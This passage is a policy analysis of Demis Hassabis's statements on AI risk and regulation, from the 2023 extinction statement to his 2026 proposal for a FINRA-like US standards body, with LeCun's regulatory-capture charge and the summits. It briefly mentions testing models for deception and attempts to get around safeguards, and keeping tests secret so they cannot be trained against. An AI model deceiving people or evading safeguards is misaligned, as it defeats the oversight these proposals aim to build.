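Hassabis also talked about risks other than extinction in 2023. In a CNBC interview on 31 October, which NBC Chicago carried, he described "three buckets" of risk. The first holds near-term harms such as misinformation, deepfakes and biased systems. In the second, bad actors use general-purpose technology for ends its makers never intended, so the main question is who can get access to it. The third is what he called technical AGI risk. Developers have to make sure an AGI is controllable, decide what values and goals to give it, and make sure it sticks to them.

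The extinction statement does not specify how AI could cause extinction, but the second and third kinds of risk are the obvious candidates, and they can overlap. When Patel asked about systems that call on other systems as tools, Hassabis agreed that combining them could produce behaviour nobody had planned. He thought some of it would be very useful and some could be harmful in the wrong hands, including those of nation states.

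A careful laboratory can work on controlling its own models and restrict who uses them, but it can do very little about anybody else's. Hassabis made this point to Mallaby when he criticised LeCun, who was confident that developers would find a safe way to build AI and then build it that way. Hassabis asked what would stop "half the world building it the wrong way" even if LeCun managed it, a question that applies just as well to Google DeepMind.

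### Building what he warned about

On Decoder, Patel objected that Google had to win in the market and that Hassabis, who had earlier in the conversation called himself an "incredibly competitive person", had still signed a warning about where such competition might lead.

Hassabis acknowledged that there was a tension between signing the statement and building AGI, which he called "a creative tension", and he quoted Google's phrase for its approach, "bold and responsible". Bold meant being optimistic about what AI could do against disease and climate change, with AlphaFold as the example, and responsible meant trying to foresee the problems that success would bring. He contrasted this with social media, which had grown enormously and done a lot of good before people realised, 15 years later, that it also had unintended consequences. He wanted AI to take a different path, though he accepted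 that there would be mistakes.

This answer explains why he wanted to build AGI and in what spirit, but not why he was building it so quickly. The benefits would still be there if AGI came more slowly, and Hassabis has since said he would have preferred a slower, CERN-like project. His comparison with social media also proves less than he wanted, because foresight would have helped there only if companies had been willing to give up some growth when they saw trouble coming. In his answer to Patel, he did not name any finding that would make Google stop or slow down. Google did hold back the largest Gemini model for a few months of testing, which is some evidence of restraint, but this delayed the model's release, not its development.

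A stronger defence, on which his objections to the pause letter depend, is that if other people will build AGI anyway, the world may be safer with a cautious laboratory in the lead. Such a laboratory can do safety research on the most capable systems, and governments are more likely to listen to its leaders. This defence holds only if the laboratory stays more careful than its rivals even when caution puts it at a disadvantage, and if its caution reduces risk by more than its presence adds by speeding up the race.

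The second condition looks doubtful for DeepMind. Its Chinchilla paper showed competitors how to train better models, and Google merged its laboratories partly to compete harder. The first condition is hard for an outsider to judge, but Hassabis's later remarks are not reassuring. McDowell reported that Hassabis said at Stanford in 2026 that the technology was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, and that he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories.

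Transformer described the heads of the AI labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each competitor does better by racing whatever the others do, so they all race even though they would all prefer that everyone slowed down. This can explain why someone sincerely worried about extinction would race towards AGI. It also suggests why the extinction statement was easier to sign than the pause letter, since Hassabis's main rivals signed it with him and it did not require any of them to stop anything.

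Hassabis could sign the statement while building AGI without contradicting himself, because a person can think a catastrophe is unlikely, want the world to prepare for it, and believe that his own participation makes it even less likely. But he was asking the public to take that last belief largely on trust, and the phrase "bold and responsible" gave them little to check it against.

### Marketing and distraction

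Fast Company Middle East's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* reported doubts about the signatories' good faith. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had already argued in March that apocalyptic talk was good marketing for someone in Altman's position, because it made the product sound very powerful.

Publicity is not a convincing explanation of Hassabis's motives. He had urged caution in a conversation with TIME in November 2022, before ChatGPT appeared and before he had a chatbot to sell. Many of the other signatories were academics with no product. He had also wanted the statement to include a sentence about benefits, which would have made it better advertising, but he signed without it. Still, a sincere warning can be good publicity. Google was building Gemini when he signed, and he did not address how the warning might affect Google's reputation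 when he explained why he signed.

Other critics thought talk of extinction drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, in Popular Science, listed their complaints, including algorithmic harm, exploited labour, stolen data and the resources AI consumes. Patel raised the same possibility when introducing the Decoder episode, citing the replacement of creative workers as his example.

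The organisers of both texts had an answer to this. The Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address harms people were already experiencing, and the Future of Life Institute said the two concerns were not mutually exclusive. Hassabis, too, put near-term harms first in his list for CNBC. But that order is weak evidence of his priorities, and his replies to Patel's specific questions are more informative.

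Patel asked about the low-paid workers in countries such as Kenya and India who label data for AI systems. Hassabis said his company had been careful to pay living wages. He expected the need for such work to shrink as AI systems learned to rate each other's answers, with people checking some of the ratings.

Hassabis was frank about false information. Patel described how Google's experimental AI search had credited his friend, the blogger John Gruber, with inventing WebKit, the software behind Apple's web browser. Hassabis conceded that every company's generative systems were "a long, long way away" from the reliability people expect of Google's search engine. But when Patel asked whether he had read the "stochastic parrots" paper, a critique of large language models that led to a dispute at Google and the departure of two of its authors, Hassabis talked about accuracy without answering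 the question.

Hassabis was willing to discuss present harms, so the charge that he was distracting from them does not fit him very well. His answers were strongest on technical faults that better research could fix, and weaker on complaints that AI harms some people while benefiting others. Patel asked whether there was a moral problem in paying people to teach a computer that might later displace other workers. Hassabis replied that he did not see it like that, because the raters were helping to make the systems safer and more useful, but he did not mention the workers who might be displaced.

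## What regulation did he ask for, and whom would it have served?

In 2023 Hassabis asked for better tests, labels on AI-generated media and international agreement, but he did not say who should enforce any of it. He largely answered that question in July 2026, when he proposed an American standards body that could eventually keep a dangerous model off the US market.

### Tests, agreement and watermarks

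When Patel asked on Decoder about the people who rate AI systems' answers, Hassabis compared their work to safety testing in other industries. He said companies needed so many raters partly because AI had no independent benchmarks yet. The practical tests he was calling for would reduce that need, but he thought developing them was too big a job for one organisation. In October the industry began to pay for some of this work through an AI Safety Fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the fund would mainly support new evaluations and red-teaming techniques. Google had founded the forum that summer with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

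Hassabis did not discuss which models would have to be tested or what would happen to a model that failed, and someone would have to decide both before a test could become a rule.

Hassabis wanted the rules to be international, whatever they turned out to be. He told Patel that he had been talking to governments, mostly the British and American ones but also the EU, about shared safeguards and agreement on deployment. Patel asked what would happen if the United States, the EU and China settled on a framework and North Korea or Iran ignored it. Hassabis conceded that this was "a possible world". He did not know how likely agreement was, given geopolitical tensions, but thought it "by far the best state" to aim for. That is a reason to seek a treaty, but it does not answer Patel's question about countries that ignore one.

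His most concrete proposal was a watermark, an encrypted signal that a generative model would put into images, audio and perhaps text as it made them, and that would be hard to remove. He compared it to a kite mark, the British symbol for products that meet a standard. Both people and future AI systems could use the watermark to identify machine-made material. This matters for future systems because developers train them partly on text from the web, which includes mistakes made by today's chatbots.

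Google released such a tool, SynthID, for images at the end of August 2023 and later extended it to text. A language model usually has several plausible options for the next word. The text version uses a secret key to tilt the model's choices slightly, and a detector with the same key checks for the resulting pattern. But a watermark identifies only the output of developers who apply one. Someone running an open-source model can switch it off, so the technique is least effective against the people most determined to deceive.

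### From a climate panel to nuclear inspectors

In the Guardian interview that October, Hassabis proposed three institutions, each more intrusive than the one before. DailyAI quoted him as saying the world had to start with "something like the IPCC" and build up from there. He would then like to see "a Cern for AI safety", and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

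The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, has scientists assess published research but does none of its own. Governments approve the main summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings afterwards. An AI version would give governments a common account of what models can do and how dangerous they are, though it could not make anyone act on it. Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, had already suggested the idea, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.

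European governments fund CERN jointly because its particle accelerators cost more than any one of them would want to pay. Physicists from many countries share the machines and publish what they find. Cost is also a problem for AI safety researchers outside the big companies, few of whom can afford the computing power to study the strongest models. The laboratory Hassabis had in mind here would do safety research. It was a smaller idea than the CERN-like project to build AGI that he later said he would have preferred.

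The IAEA sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It cannot punish a country, but it can report one to the UN Security Council. AI inspectors would have a harder job, because uranium is scarce and measurable, whereas anyone who holds a trained model can copy it. An AI agency would probably have to watch data centres rather than the models themselves. Hassabis wanted the agency to audit "these things" but did not say which things, or what it could do about a bad result.

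Governments agree more readily to read a report than to admit inspectors, so starting with reports was sensible, but it was also slow. Hassabis complained that the world had taken "too long" to respond to climate change and could not risk the same delay with AI. Yet the IPCC was an early step in that slow response. Governments set it up in 1988 and took another nine years, roughly as long as Hassabis thought AGI might take, to adopt the Kyoto Protocol. That was the first treaty with binding limits on emissions, and the United States never ratified it.

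### Open-source models

Open-source models are the hardest to regulate under any of these schemes. A company that finds a fault in a closed model can fix it or shut the model off for every user. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies, and users can retrain the model to drop its refusals. Hassabis told Patel that people without the skill to build a powerful system could still "reconfigure" one that was already available.

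Patel said a government can tell Google and Microsoft what they may run in their data centres and hold their executives accountable, but asked whether Hassabis would accept limits on what a person's MacBook or Intel's chips could do. Hassabis said he did worry about this. He thought openness, which speeds up science and gives many developers access, was fine for now because the systems were not very powerful. As they became more powerful and general, he said, governments would have to consider how to restrict, control or monitor access. "I don't have any answers for you," he said, because he thought people from across society had to weigh the benefits against the risks.

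This was candid, but there was a partial answer. A laptop can run a modest model, but training one of the most powerful takes a data centre full of specialised chips. A government could therefore require tests from the few organisations that train such models, before they publish anything, and leave laptops alone. That would work for developers within the government's reach, but not for models published from a country outside the scheme.

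Hassabis had made little progress on the problem by February 2025, when he asked in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, "How do you stop bad actors repurposing general purpose technology for harmful ends?" He had used almost the same words on Decoder.

### LeCun's accusation

His dispute with Meta's Yann LeCun also centred on access to models. On 29 October 2023, three days before the Bletchley summit, LeCun wrote on X that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying". He argued that if their "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, regulation would wipe out open-source AI and a few companies from the American West Coast and China would control the technology, which he considered a catastrophe in itself.

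LeCun accepted some rules. NBC Chicago quoted him as trusting in "people's creativity, democracy, market forces, and product regulations", and he believed researchers could build AI that was safe and under human control.

On CNBC that Tuesday, Hassabis disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and denied that his company was seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that the regulated companies shape to serve themselves. He repeated his point from Decoder that the discussion should not wait until "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". That concern explains why he wanted rules soon, but a company seeking regulatory capture would also want them soon.

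LeCun had made two claims, one about why Hassabis wanted regulation and one about what regulation would do. He inferred the motive from the companies' interests. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, did the same more cautiously, saying that many large companies "would find it convenient" not to compete with open-source language models (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*).

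Google had that interest. Earlier in 2023, one of its engineers had warned in a leaked memo that the company had "no moat", meaning no lasting advantage, because open-source models were catching up. Hassabis told Patel that the memo was real but that he disagreed with its conclusions. In the same answer, though, he said that decisions about openness involved commercial considerations as well as safety.

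But having a commercial interest in regulation does not prove that Hassabis asked for it for that reason. He had urged caution before ChatGPT showed that chatbots were a business worth protecting, and DeepMind had released AlphaFold openly. Geoffrey Hinton answered Ng by pointing out that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His example shows that a person can hold these fears without a company to protect, though it is not evidence about Hassabis. Meta also had commercial interests. It had released its Llama 2 model openly in July, and just before the Bletchley summit its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, called fears about AI a "moral panic". Commercial interest probably made it easier for each side to believe its own argument, but outsiders cannot say much more than that.

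A rule has the same effect whatever the motives of the people who asked for it. A compulsory test takes a larger share of a small developer's budget than of Google's. Limits on publishing model parameters would have hurt Meta, which gave its models away, but barely affected Google, which kept its strongest models on its own servers. LeCun was therefore largely right that controls on access would favour the closed laboratories, even if they also protected the public.

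But most of what Hassabis had proposed by then would not have restricted anyone. A scientific panel would have written reports, and a shared safety laboratory would have spread knowledge beyond the companies. Only the auditor could have shut out a competitor, depending on which models it covered. In his prediction, LeCun also overlooked the cost of training, which was already confining the most advanced work to a few rich companies even without regulation.

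### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Before the summit, Google DeepMind was advising the British government on its approach to AI. Some American officials and some members of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's party saw China's attendance as a risk to national security. Hassabis told CNBC that AI was "a global technology" and that there should be as much dialogue as possible, "at least on a scientific level". Asked whether his company was open to working with China, he said, "I think we have to talk to everyone at this stage." This fits his objection to the pause letter, that a halt without China would achieve nothing.

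China attended the summit, and on the first day it joined the United States, the EU and 26 other countries in the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they created no binding rules. On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with Google DeepMind and other companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do this. The summit also commissioned a scientific report under Yoshua Bengio, the closest equivalent to the climate-style panel Hassabis wanted. Governments have not built the CERN-style body for AI safety or the inspectorate he proposed.

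Some AI companies had already begun in September 2023 to write down the conditions that would trigger action. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR lists Google DeepMind among the twelve that had published one. Google DeepMind's protocol names levels of dangerous capability at which the company should strengthen its safeguards, whereas Hassabis had given no such threshold in 2023. But the company chose these levels itself and also judges whether a model has reached them.

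At the Paris summit of February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a communiqué that critics had already faulted for lacking enforceable commitments. Hassabis told Axios that international rules seemed "very difficult for the world to do" and again compared AI with climate change. He still insisted that the rules had "to be international" but had no specific plan for achieving this.

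### The American standards body

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis published a plan that one country could start alone. It followed a dispute in June, when the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

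Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private body that brokerage firms fund. It writes rules for American brokers, examines them and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hassabis wanted a similar body for AI, with federal oversight, funding mostly from the industry, and a board that included independent experts and open-source representatives. He told Axios that independent members should be the majority.

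Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually keep some of them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Once the process had proved effective, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

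| | 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Not settled; more than one organisation | A US standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Which models | The most advanced systems, undefined | Those that reach set scores on regularly updated benchmarks |
| Result of failing | Not stated | Nothing compulsory at first, later no US deployment |
| Open-source models | No answer | The same tests as closed models, if powerful enough |
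| Watermarks | Images, audio, perhaps text | Images, as one of the practices the tests check |
| International rules | A scientific panel first, auditors perhaps one day | An American scheme first, shared standards later |

Hassabis's call for practical evaluations barely changed and became the centre of the plan. His route to international rules changed most. In 2023 he wanted countries to agree on the science before any audits, but in 2026 he wanted the United States to start testing and hoped that others would follow, which was probably more realistic after Paris.

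He also now had an answer to LeCun, because the plan exempted weaker models from start-ups and universities. But if the body keeps raising its thresholds as the best models improve, a model that counted as dangerous one year could fall below them the next without becoming any safer. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models could have the cyber abilities that were then causing alarm, along with worse biological and nuclear ones. Fixed thresholds for those abilities would deal with this better than thresholds that rise with the best models.

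The 30-day provision is also weak because "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model the day before release would comply. And a test before release cannot catch what a model does earlier, inside the laboratory.

### Critics, and the plan without the government

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three policy specialists writing for the Council on Foreign Relations said that a FINRA-like body could be a reasonable answer if its designers got the details right. Their main worry was industry funding, which they compared to companies paying the agencies that rated their debt, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They wanted the laboratories to pay for shared testing equipment, but only non-industry money to pay for defining "safe". They also doubted that allied governments would accept an American, industry-funded body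 as the judge of international standards, and pointed out that evaluators could still see models only if the companies allowed it.

Others disagreed about who should have the power. Amodei had called for a government agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block unsafe models. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dispute was never about whether AI needs guardrails but "over who writes them". By then the government was holding back models "based on unspecified criteria", according to the advocacy group ARI, and something had to replace that arrangement.

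Hassabis had told Axios that he hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026. According to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the White House considered a version of it and drafted an executive order, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Their Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nick Clegg, who had since left Meta, was among the critics of letting the industry regulate itself.

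This version is closer to what LeCun feared than anything Hassabis proposed in 2023. The companies of the three men LeCun accused are writing the standards. Hassabis did not ask for this outcome, since his own plan included federal oversight. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an account on a Chinese financial news site, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia helped stall the federal version by publicly opposing it. Meta and many open-source developers will probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though stronger models could bring them in later. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers will be shut out of writing its standards.

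Expulsion from FINRA is a serious penalty because federal law requires most brokers to be members. No law would require an AI developer to join the new authority, and its founders have not explained what it could do to a member that ignored its standards.
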